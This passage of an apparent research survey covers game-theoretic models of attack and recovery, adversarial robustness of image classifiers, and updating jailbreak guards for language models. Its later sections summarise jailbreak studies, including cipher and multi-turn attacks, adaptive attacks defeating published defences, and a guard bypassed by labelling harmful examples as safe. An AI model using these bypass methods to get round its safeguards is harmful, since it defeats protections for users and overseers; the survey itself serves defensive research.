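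The reactive defender can also beat a defender who plans ahead but guesses wrong about what attackers want. Suppose ten targets look identical, but only one is worth anything to the attacker. A planner who doesn't know which one it is will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return will be ten times what it would have been if the planner had known. The reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

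The result requires that no single attack be catastrophic, because the defender needs another round to use what they have learned. It also requires a liquid budget, meaning one the defender can move without penalty, as when a manager reassigns staff from firewall rules to database access. The third move adds the assumption that the defender sees every attack after it happens.

How the defender learns also matters. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example of a defender who always plays the best reply to the past frequencies of two kinds of attack. Strategy A earns the defender −1/4 against the first kind and 3/4 against the second, while strategy B earns 7/12 and 1/2. The defender therefore picks A whenever the second kind makes up more than 10/13 of the attacks so far. An attacker who knows this can repeat a cycle of 13 attacks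 that makes the defender choose wrongly in five of the 13 rounds. Keeping a record of all past attacks is therefore not enough if the defender switches strategies completely whenever the frequencies cross a threshold. The gradual update avoids these abrupt switches.

After a breach, Barth and colleagues would have the defender find out how it happened, move some resources towards the route the attacker used, and carry on. One could apply this to a learned model by treating each type of attack as an edge and the share of training devoted to it as the budget. The game allows for repairs that weaken other protection, because adding to one edge's budget leaves less for the others. But Barth and colleagues' defender knows exactly how much each edge gains and loses. Dai and Cianfarani's group could learn how much ℓ2 robustness their model had lost through retraining on StAdv only by testing the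 new model. Moving the budget again would not have restored that robustness without another round of training.

### FlipIt and hidden takeovers

Many intruders try to stay unnoticed. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, designed a game for such cases at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company that had itself suffered a serious intrusion. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a secret key or a computer. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, and each move has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who was in control only by moving, and a player who already had control has wasted the cost. Each player's benefit is

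(share of time in control) − (cost per move × moves per unit of time).

Suppose a defender reinstalls a server every 10 days, and an attacker breaks in every 20 days on an independent schedule. The chance that a break-in falls within any given 10-day interval is 10/20, or one half. A break-in is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so when one occurs, the attacker holds the server for 5 of the 10 days on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In general, the share is δ₀/(2δ₁), where δ₀ is the time between resets and δ₁ the time between break-ins, as long as the defender resets the server at least as often as the attacker breaks in.

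Suppose each reset is as bad for the defender as losing 2.5 days of control, and each break-in is as bad for the attacker as losing 5 days. The defender's benefit is then 3/4 − 2.5/10 = 0.5, and the attacker's is 1/4 − 5/20 = 0. With these values, van Dijk and colleagues' formula gives this pair of schedules as the Nash equilibrium among players who move at regular intervals. The defender has no reason to change its schedule, even though the attacker is in control a quarter of the time.

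The defender can do better by committing to slightly more frequent resets, one every 9 days. A break-in then wins the attacker at most 4.5 days of control on average but still costs 5, so an attacker who knows the rate will give up. The defender keeps control the whole time, with a benefit of 1 − 2.5/9, or about 0.72. This only works because resets are cheap compared with attacks. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise designers to make resets cheap, for instance by running servers as virtual machines, which staff can restore from a clean copy.

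Regular resets fail against an attacker who can find out when the last one happened, because the attacker can break in just after each reset and keep control almost all the time. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend resetting at random intervals, and they criticise the common policy of making users change their passwords every 90 days. If the chance of a reset in the next hour is always the same, knowing the time of the last one is useless, and the attacker's best strategy is to attack at regular intervals. The defender could instead reset so often that even an attacker who knows the time of the last reset gives up. With the costs above, that means resetting more often than every 5 days, which leaves the defender a benefit of less than 0.5.

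FlipIt prescribes routine recovery, in which the defender resets the system on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Its main score is the share of time the defender is in control, much like the availability measure that Brtis and colleagues suggest for resilience. The game suits learned models when a reset removes the attacker, for example after someone has stolen an operator's password or replaced the model's files with a poisoned version.

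FlipIt suits evasion less well. After a reinstall, an attacker can resubmit the image that fooled the classifier, so the second takeover takes almost no effort, whereas in FlipIt every takeover takes as much effort as the first. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a closer variant in which each player has a low-effort move and a high-effort one, and patching a machine wins it back from an attacker who used a published exploit but not from one who used an unknown flaw. For a classifier, the high-effort move would be to deploy a model that resists the new attack. Even then, the game has only one resource, which belongs wholly to one side or the other, so it can't describe a new model that resists spatial attacks but is vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks again.

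### Healing in cryptography

Cryptographers also define security by games. In the usual game for a protocol that sets up secret keys, the adversary controls the network and may demand some of the participants' secrets. The adversary then picks one conversation, receives either its real key or a random string with equal probability, and wins by telling which it is noticeably more often than chance. The rules have to forbid demands that would make this trivial. According to *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018), cryptographers used to think that one such demand was asking for the other person's long-term key before the conversation began. Someone who has Alice's key can pretend to be Alice, so it seemed impossible to secure Bob's conversation with her.

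*On post-compromise security*, by Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, relaxed that rule in two ways. In the weaker version, the adversary can use Alice's key for a while but can't copy it, for example through temporary access to a hardware device that signs messages but never releases the key. A simple protocol still fails, because the adversary can get a message signed during that time and use it after losing access. If Bob sends a fresh random number each time for Alice to sign, a signature obtained in advance won't work.

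In the stronger version, the adversary has a copy of the key. Garratt proves that no protocol can then succeed if it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, because the adversary can compute everything Alice can. The remedy is for each conversation to produce an extra secret that the next one uses. If Alice and Bob complete a single exchange without interference, they share a secret that the adversary lacks, and later conversations are safe again. The messaging protocol Signal has this property. In a talk, *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, Garratt explained that, in practice, someone who steals the keys has to start attacking at once and keep attacking to read later conversations.

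Here the rules allow the attacker to steal the key, and the defender can still win afterwards. The users don't have to notice the theft, because ordinary use of the protocol restores security. This is probably the clearest example of a security game that continues after the attacker succeeds.

Replacing a secret repairs a cryptographic system because the new secret is random and the old one gives no clue to it. A retrained classifier is rarely so independent of its predecessor. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which an attacker practised on a local stand-in and produced examples that fooled other models of the same family at a high rate, without querying them. The attacker's images could therefore still work after the defender retrains the same kind of network from a different random start. Retraining can also remove protection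 against old attacks, whereas a new secret doesn't make an earlier attack on the protocol possible again.

### Games in which a breach is a state

A Markov game is a more flexible way to represent recovery. At each step the game is in some state, both players act, and their actions determine what each player gains or loses and the probability of each possible next state. "Breached" can be one of the states, and a repair is an action that may lead out of it.

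*CSLE* (2026), a software platform for automated security management, includes a simple decision problem of this kind with several copies of a service. A copy that an attacker has compromised stays compromised until the defender restores it. The defender sees only alerts, which don't reliably show whether a copy is compromised. The penalty is 2 per step for leaving a compromised copy running and 1 for restoring a healthy one. Over a single step, the defender should restore a copy once the probability p that it is compromised exceeds one third, because the expected penalty for leaving it running, 2p, is then greater than the expected penalty for restoring it, 1 − p. The attacker in this problem follows fixed probabilities, but in a related game on the same platform, the attacker chooses which machines to attack.

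*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates whole networks. Devices do useful work, an attacker spreads between them using exploits from a public database of vulnerabilities, and the defender can reset a device, which takes it offline for a time. To model unknown flaws, the simulator tells both players how likely each possible exploit is, but tells only the attacker which ones it has. The authors applied the simulator to Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that has compromised critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021. They computed approximate equilibrium strategies for both sides, which tended to do better than simple rules of thumb.

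Such models can support advice that a one-shot game couldn't. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) models multi-step attacks, with defences that sometimes stop them and resets that sometimes fail. Even with perfect detection, fighting every attack in progress can be the wrong long-run policy, because constant countermeasures may do more harm than an occasional breach followed by a reset. Kreidl also shows what determines whether to reset before or after an attack succeeds.

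A game can also show what faster repair is worth. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) let a defender pay for two things: finding a vulnerability before the attacker does, at a rate m, and repairing the system after a breach, at a rate μ. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search. Let v be the value to the attacker of each unit of time in control, r the productivity of the search, and c its cost per unit of effort. Majumdar and Chavan proved that the attacker gives up exactly when

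m × μ ≥ vr/c.

Quick repair can make up for slow discovery, because an attacker who expects to lose access soon has less reason to try. In one of their numerical examples, attacks are too cheap to deter. A defender who can buy only discovery and one who can buy both discovery and repair each have a 58% chance of a breach. The attacker's expected time in control is 0.58 units against the first defender and 0.25 against the second. Scoring only whether a breach happened would rank the two defenders equal. The parameters are illustrative, though, and a real defender would have to estimate the attacker's costs and gains, which the robustness game does not require.

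A game can have many moves and still leave out recovery. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) describes a repeated game in which an intruder moves through a network while the defender is inactive, and the defender steps in at random times to push the intruder back. The game ends, and the defender loses, as soon as the intruder reaches the critical asset. *CoER* (2026) treats prompt injection as a Markov game between an attacker and a language model that uses tools. The attacker can plant several texts in one task and adapt each to the effects of the previous one, but both players' histories reset before the next task. Neither game covers what to do after a successful attack. To include that, a designer has to let play continue after the breach and carry its consequences forward.

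### Repairs that don't last

Most of these games assume that a repair stays in place until the attacker does something new. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) is a particularly clear example. The attacker must complete k steps, and the defender learns from the attack moves they observe. After l observations, the defender detects and stops the next move with probability f(l). The defender's knowledge, l, never decreases. If f(l) levels off below 1, the attacker reaches the goal in a time that grows only polynomially with k. For example, if the defender catches 90% of moves and each missed move advances the attacker one step, 50 steps take about 500 moves. If the chance of a miss instead shrinks as fast as 1/l², the defender contains the attack, because the expected number of misses is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, however long the attacker continues.

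Majumdar and Chavan explicitly make the same kind of assumption for AI systems and call it retention. Suppose there is a fixed list of N attacks, and in each round the defender has at least a probability p of finding any given attack that still works. If every attack the defender finds gets an effective repair, and no later update undoes a repair, the chance that any attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − p)^t. With 1,000 attacks and p = 5%, there is at least a 99% chance that none of them still works after 225 rounds.

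This conclusion fails if the defender forgets even a small share of its fixes. Suppose p is exactly 5%, and each round's update also has a 1% chance of reopening each closed attack. In the long run, each attack works 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or one sixth, of the time, so on average about 167 of the 1,000 are open. More rounds won't reduce that number unless the defender also finds attacks faster or forgets fewer fixes.

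A defender can forget less by continuing to train on old attacks. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), an attacker repeatedly modifies malicious programs to evade a learned detector, and after each round the defender retrains on the attacks from every round so far. The rounds stop when further updates no longer reduce the evasion rate by much. Retraining on old attacks should help prevent the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, where each new spam filter learned only from the latest emails. But it doesn't guarantee that the new model resists those attacks.

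Majumdar and Chavan propose checking each update to an input filter against a growing collection of past attacks and another of harmless prompts. The defender would accept the update only if it blocks everything in the first collection and nothing in the second. They built a demonstration using a proof checker and attacks from an existing testing tool. The check covers only the recorded prompts, so a reworded version of an old attack could still get through.

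Tsingenopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the classifier unchanged. They assume that a model can't revise its decisions while someone is attacking it. Their Markov game models the system around the classifier, which can refuse to answer suspicious queries or give misleading answers. In tests on image classifiers, attackers who adapted to these responses got past defences that followed fixed rules, so the defender had to adapt too. The game captures the exchange during an attack well, but the classifier has the same weaknesses at the end as at the start.

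If operators retrain a learned model after each breach, the game would need to include the chance that an update brings back old weaknesses or harms ordinary performance. Majumdar and Chavan suggest future work on a repeated game with uncertain capabilities, imperfect retention and limits on the harm to ordinary performance.

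## Can the attacks be listed before deployment?

The one-shot game covers what matters if a defender can list every attack in advance as an attack space T and build a model that withstands them all. Rules about recovery would then rarely apply. But if attackers keep finding changes that nobody put into T, a defender who wins the game should still expect breaches from those changes.

A clear description of the attack space can still be useless to a defender. For example, the space might be described as every change that leaves a picture looking the same to a person, but nobody has turned that description into a formula that a training algorithm can use exactly. Defenders instead train on a few formulas that each cover part of that space.

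### The evidence from images

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types included ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, colour shifts, small shifts in pixel positions, and distortions based on JPEG compression. No model had been trained on all nine types. The 180 attacks are only a sample, since infinitely many changes to an image leave its class the same to the eye.

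The benchmark scores a model on each attack by comparing it with a specialist, a small network trained against that attack alone. If the model's accuracy is 30% and the specialist's is 60%, the model scores 50. The best average score was 67.76, but the highest score any model got on its worst attack was 3.30. Dai and Xiang's group later cited this as 3.3% robustness. The model's accuracy on that attack must be below 3.3%, because the specialist also gets some images wrong. Random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%.

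The two models with the best worst-case scores were trained on image changes that are small by a measure of perceived difference. This is probably the most direct attempt to define which changes people don't notice, but some attacks still defeated the models almost completely. Greater scale didn't solve the problem either. In separate tests, adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score, and larger networks generally scored lower than smaller ones.

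In 2025 Dai and Cianfarani's group trained networks on one type of attack and tested them on twelve, including simulated snow and kaleidoscope patterns. In some training runs, they added a penalty when random noise in an image changed the network's output scores. The table gives percentage accuracies for four of the networks. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network gets right under all twelve attacks.

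| Trained on | Noise penalty | Clean | Average of 12 attacks | Lowest single attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | no | 91.08 | 44.25 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | yes | 88.34 | 49.16 | 22.57 | 6.23 |
| ℓ∞ | no | 85.53 | 48.66 | 6.34 | 1.31 |
| ℓ∞ | yes | 78.04 | 51.63 | 26.57 | 8.36 |

Union accuracy can be far below average accuracy because different attacks fool a network on different images. If one attack works on half the images and another works on the other half, the average accuracy is 50% and the union accuracy is zero.

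The first network in the table is especially vulnerable to one attack, StAdv, which reduces its accuracy to 0.79%. Its union accuracy can't be higher than that, but its average accuracy is, because it averages about 48% against the other eleven attacks. No single attack is as effective against the last network. If the attacks fooled it on the same images as much as possible, its union accuracy would be 26.57%, its lowest accuracy against any one attack. If the attacks' successes were unrelated, it would be about 0.02%, the product of the twelve accuracies. The actual figure is 8.36%, so the failures overlap a good deal, but many images that survive one attack fall to another. The network's accuracy is 51.63% against an attacker who picks a method at random and 8.36% against one who picks the best method for each image.

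Each of these networks trained on only one of the twelve attacks, whereas a defender in the one-shot game could put all twelve into T. The same group tried training on a full list of four attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and a colour attack. An ordinary ℓ2-trained network had a union accuracy of 1.24% over the four, while a network trained on whichever of the four was worst for each image reached 37.44%. That still left a robust error of 62.56%, even though the network had trained on every attack in the test. An ℓ2-trained network with a penalty on how far an attack could move its scores reached 31.27% without training on the other three attacks, so better generalisation achieved most of the gain from training on the full list.

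The list would also have gone out of date. A defender who listed every published attack in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues published their method of adversarial training, would have missed StAdv (2018), the colour attack (2019), and attacks based on perceived difference (2021).

### The evidence from language models

The attack space for a jailbreak is easy to describe, because the user may type anything. But it is too large to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of only 20 pieces. Developers have therefore often tested defences on a short, fixed list of prompts that worked against earlier models.

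Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against one defence, which trains the model on known attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% and the fourth let through 71%. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

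Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their results are less informative about attackers with little money or skill. They also drew a different lesson than Dai and Xiang's group did, and want researchers to test defences against much stronger adaptive attackers, which the one-shot game already requires in principle. Their attacks were technically inside T, since T contained every text the attacker could submit, but knowing this helps an operator little. After an ℓ2 breach, the defender knows what kind of change to train against, whereas "any text" gives almost no guidance.

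Official testers have also continued to get past safeguards. In December 2025 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although experts took longer to find them for some models and types of request. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

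Other tests suggest that a list of known attacks is still useful. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined known jailbreak methods into several hundred thousand prompts and ran them against four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. FAR.AI cautions that its tests covered only a sample of attacks and that skilled attackers would probably do better.

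*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests, supports the same conclusion. Both models resisted most attacks and almost completely stopped fixed disguises of a request. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. Developers also test against lists of known attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes re-testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier periods and running new automated attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that monitor the system, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

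A list can therefore stop old attacks from working again and make new ones harder to find, but the evidence gives little reason to think it can cover everything an adaptive attacker will try.

### Attack spaces with a real boundary

Some attack spaces are small enough to check completely. Suppose a model reads a form with 20 yes-or-no answers, and an applicant can falsify at most three of them without being caught. Each truthful form has 1,351 possible versions, including the original. The developer can run the model on all of them and find the worst one.

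A space of attacks can also be far too large to list but limited in a way that permits a proof of robustness. Dai and colleagues mention certified defences against image patches and against geometric transformations such as rotation. One patch defence exploits the patch's limited size by classifying many narrow strips of the image separately and taking a vote.

Suppose a classifier divides an image 32 pixels wide into vertical strips 4 pixels wide, one from each of the 32 starting positions, wrapping around at the edge. Each strip gets one vote on the image's class. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. In the worst case, it moves eight votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. The patch therefore can't change the prediction if the lead is more than 16 votes. For example, if the leading class has 25 votes and the runner-up has 7,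 the result after the attack is still at least 17 to 15.

This guarantee covers every pattern the attacker could put on the patch, including ones nobody has thought of. The defender only needs to know how large the patch can be. If it is 7 pixels wide, it can touch ten strips, and a lead of 18 votes is no longer enough. The one-shot game works well here if something outside the model limits the attacker. For example, a large sticker on a road sign might attract attention, but an attacker who can replace the whole sign isn't limited to a patch.

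### Learning the attack space from attacks

A defender can sometimes guarantee that attacks will stop succeeding, even without a list of them or a known limit on them. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that finds out about T only through attacks. Its results apply to any T, for tasks with two labels.

In one version, the learner faces a live attacker who sees the current classifier and chooses changes within T. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its true label, and can update the classifier. If at least one classifier in the permitted set H withstands every change in T, the learner can limit the total number of successful attacks to the Littlestone dimension of H, however long the contest lasts. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force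 on the best possible learner by choosing labelled examples one at a time, provided some classifier in H fits them all.

For example, an alarm has to sound whenever a reading is above the right cutoff, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. An attacker can distort readings by an unknown amount, but at least one cutoff gives the right answer despite every permitted distortion. The defender always uses the middle remaining cutoff. Each successful attack rules out at least half of the remaining cutoffs, so after ten successes only one is left, and the attacker can't beat it. Montasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can force about five successes in such a problem against any learner, even one that knows the distribution of ordinary readings perfectly. A defender who doesn't know T must therefore accept some successful attacks.

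The learning can happen before deployment if the defender has a perfect attack tool. Given a classifier and an example, the tool either finds a change in T that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The defender runs it over the training set, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and repeats until a full pass finds no more. Again, the number of updates can't exceed the Littlestone dimension. But someone has to know T to build the tool, and a perfect search is usually infeasible. With an imperfect tool such as PGD, the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same tool, so a better search may still fool the classifier.

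Not knowing T also makes some problems unsolvable. If T is known, a defender can learn robustly from any H with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. If the defender has only the perfect tool, H must also have a finite Littlestone dimension. Cutoffs on a continuous line have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can always choose another reading that falls between two cutoffs that are still possible.

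Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network's Littlestone dimension is finite, but the bound it places on failures may be too large to help. The dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers in H. The WideResNet-28-10 from the image experiments has about 36 million parameters. If each takes 32 bits, a two-label version could suffer more than a billion successful attacks before this bound guarantees that it will stop failing. The true dimension could be much lower, but nobody has a practical method that limits such a network's failures to that number.

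The union accuracies above also cast doubt on the assumption that some classifier in H withstands every attack on images. Without that assumption, a simple method with a perfect tool guarantees a robust error of at most about twice the best achievable. If the best network in H has a robust error of 30%, the guarantee is about 60%. Montasser and colleagues left this case open for a live attacker. They concede that their methods may not be easy to implement yet, but suggest that a general procedure for turning any new attack into a defence could at least help defenders respond faster.

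## Can a breached model be repaired quickly without losing old protection?

If defenders can't list every attack in advance, a model's security depends heavily on how well they can repair it after a new attack succeeds. A good repair is quick, stops the new attack, and preserves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its protection against older attacks. Researchers have tried retraining the model, updating a filter that screens its inputs, and replacing it with another model that makes different mistakes.

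### Retraining on one attack after another

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Dai and Cianfarani's group studied it with a defender who learns about four attacks one at a time: ℓ2 changes, the spatial attack StAdv, ℓ∞ changes and a colour attack called ReColor. They first trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ2 changes for 100 passes through the training images. After each new attack, they fine-tuned the model, continuing to train it from its current parameters for ten more passes. They call this procedure continual robust training. As in CAR, the defender knows the form of each new attack.

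The simplest update is to train on the new attack alone. In the earlier example with StAdv, this cut the model's accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 69.70% to 45.45%. The next update, on ℓ∞ changes, cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.50% to 11.17% but raised accuracy under ℓ2 attack to 70.53%. How much a model forgets therefore depends on which attack comes next. Training against ℓ∞ changes seems to help against ℓ2 changes, probably because both attacks, unlike StAdv, limit how far pixel values can move. After the model had trained on all four attacks in turn, its union accuracy was 2.49%.

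A common remedy is replay, in which the developer keeps training on old attacks as well as the new one. The group tried two versions. In the first, the developer runs every known attack on each image and trains on whichever does the most damage. Training takes longer with each added attack. In the second, the developer picks one attack for each batch of images, with a probability proportional to the model's recent error under that attack. If the model errs on 30% of images under ℓ2 attack and on 60% under StAdv, about two thirds of the batches will use StAdv.

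### Limiting how far an attack can move the scores

The group's other remedy is the extra penalty, or regularizer, from the worked example. If h(x) is the list of class scores for an image x, the penalty is

R(h) = (1/m) Σᵢ max over x′ in T(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂,

which is the largest distance that a permitted change can move the scores, averaged over m training images. The developer minimises the usual adversarial loss plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the true maximum would be slow, so the group approximated it with a single gradient step.

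They chose this penalty because of a bound they proved. Let L₁ and L₂ be one model's average losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger. Suppose the loss has an upper limit and never changes by more than M times the distance the scores move. Then, with high probability,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M × (1/n) Σᵢ [d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ)] + D.

Here d₁(xᵢ) and d₂(xᵢ) are the farthest the first and second attacks can move the scores of image xᵢ. D allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images n grows. The main step of the proof is to add these two distances. If one attack can move an image's scores by at most 1 and the other by at most 3, the scores of the two altered images are at most 4 apart, so their losses differ by at most 4M. A model whose scores hardly move under either attack must therefore do about equally well against both.

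The bound supports the penalty less strongly than it may appear to. It compares two attacks on the same model, so it doesn't limit how much the model forgets during an update, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't extended it to models before and after fine-tuning. It also includes the distance for the new attack, which a defender can't reduce directly before knowing the attack. The usual losses don't quite meet its conditions either, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and the error count can jump between 0 and 1 after even a tiny change in the scores.

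The experiments are more persuasive. With the penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, an update on StAdv alone cut accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 69.84% to 62.22%, a loss of about 8 percentage points, compared with 24 without the penalty. Part of this improvement may come from a better starting point, since the penalised model already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv before it trained on that attack. To test the penalty in fine-tuning alone, the researchers took models trained without it and fine-tuned them on 144 pairs of old and new attacks. These tests used ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. The penalty raised union accuracy for most pairs. The noise penalty, which takes less computation and had helped in initial training, often lowered union accuracy in fine-tuning.

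### Repairing the model before a deadline

The table shows the worst-case error over all the attacks known so far (100% minus the union accuracy) and the training time for each update. In the rows with the penalty, the group used it from the start.

| Fine-tuning method | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 58.95%, 2.78 h | 92.05%, 1.57 h | 97.51%, 3.11 h |
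| New attack only, with penalty | 44.96%, 4.24 h | 63.34%, 2.26 h | 80.80%, 4.24 h |
| Worst known attack on each image | 48.68%, 4.00 h | 64.82%, 5.62 h | 63.98%, 8.45 h |
| One attack per batch | 51.87%, 2.40 h | 71.04%, 2.27 h | 70.56%, 2.34 h |
| One attack per batch, with penalty | 44.17%, 3.47 h | 64.32%, 2.87 h | 65.08%, 3.35 h |

If the long-run limit on robust error is 45% (δ_k = 0.45) and the grace period is four hours, only the last method passes after StAdv appears. Training on the new attack alone with the penalty also gets the error below 45%, but takes about 14 minutes too long. Once ℓ∞ changes appear too, no method comes close to 45%. More time would probably not have helped much, because even 61.09 hours of training from scratch on all four attacks left an error of 62.56%.

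If the task could tolerate an error of 66%, the last method would meet the four-hour deadline after all three new attacks. Training on the worst attack for each image would also keep the error low enough, but it would miss the deadline after the second and third attacks.

The defender must also keep worst-case error within a short-term limit during the hours before the repair is ready. When StAdv appears, the ordinary ℓ2-trained model has a worst-case error of at least 97.92%. The penalised model's error is between 51.77% and 68.73%, because its union accuracy over the two attacks can't be higher than its accuracy under StAdv or lower than its union accuracy over all four. If the short-term limit is 70% (δ_u = 0.70), a defender using the ordinary model loses before fine-tuning can start, while one using the penalised model stays within the limit. However, the penalised model's clean error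 is 13.97% after the StAdv update, so it would fail the 10% limit used in earlier examples.

The group emphasizes total training time. The full sequence with one attack per batch and the penalty took 26.86 hours and reached a union accuracy of 34.92%, while the best method that trained from scratch took 61.09 hours and reached 37.44%. But 17.17 of the 26.86 hours were initial training, before any new attack appeared. A defender who has just learned of ReColor needs only the last 3.35 hours.

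The penalty looks less impressive when compared with simpler fine-tuning. Training on the worst attack for each image, without the penalty, took 26.75 hours in total and reached 36.02%. The penalty made individual updates faster and gave better protection when a new attack first appeared, but it didn't improve the final result. On ImageNette and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning. The researchers consider the best approach an open question. A real repair would take longer than these times, which don't include testing and deployment.

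### Updating a filter

Developers can respond to a new jailbreak without retraining the whole language model. Many put a guard in front of it, a smaller model that blocks prompts it classifies as unsafe. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how quickly a defender could update such a guard. It used six jailbreak strategies, including one that writes harmful requests in a cipher and another that steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns.

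In the main test, the defender sees one successful example of each strategy. A language model then writes up to 1,000 variations that ask for other harmful things, and the defender trains the guard on these and an equal number of harmless prompts. Averaged over three language models, this cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold.

Attackers rarely reuse a blocked method unchanged, so Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions that the guard had not seen. For instance, they trained the guard on requests in a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, then tested it on requests in Morse code. The success rate of altered attacks fell more than 15-fold. If an attack had worked half the time before the update, a 240-fold cut would leave a success rate of about 0.2%, and a 15-fold cut about 3.3%.

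The variations accounted for much of the improvement. Updating the model without them left an average success rate of 12% across the original and altered attacks. Using 1,000 variations per strategy reduced that to about 1.3%. Another defence, which used a language model to write text-matching rules for each attack, also did well against the original strategies but was noticeably worse against altered ones.

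Blocking more prompts can mean refusing more harmless ones. Peng and colleagues measured this effect using real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. All five defences increased refusals by a margin the researchers considered acceptable, and retraining the guard increased them least. But this comparison may make the retrained guard look better than it is. As the researchers point out, it had trained on prompts from the same collection, while the original guard most likely had not.

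Because the guard learned about all six strategies in one update, the experiment doesn't show whether a fix would survive later updates. Attackers can also target the guard. One strategy fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, and the guard initially blocked every attempt. The researchers got past it by adding to each example a claim that the message was safe. They also warn that attackers who know how the defender updates the guard might design attacks with that procedure in mind.

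### Guards that go through many updates

Guards need repeated updates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a classifier on one month of jailbreaks and found that a fixed classifier eventually stops working as attacks change. The attacks changed fairly slowly, which favours a defender who updates regularly, but the paper's updating method would do poorly against a completely new technique.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, studied how such updates affect a guard's original abilities. They first tested an existing guard, LlamaGuard-8B, which caught 72% of a set of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests rewritten in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. Their own guard has 137 million parameters, compared with LlamaGuard's 8 billion, and each update changes only a small part of it. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best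 performance against a new jailbreak, while LlamaGuard needed four. The slowest cases took 38 and 44 steps, respectively.

After the final update, the new guard had an F1 score of 85% on prompts like those in its original training, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful. The new guard's score varied by about 0.4 points during the updates, so it forgot little of its original training. This doesn't show whether it could still block the first jailbreak after learning to block the last.

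The strongest evidence that operators can repair a guard repeatedly comes from a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that has produced most updates to a guard at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies since April 2026. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, AI agents do most of the remaining work.

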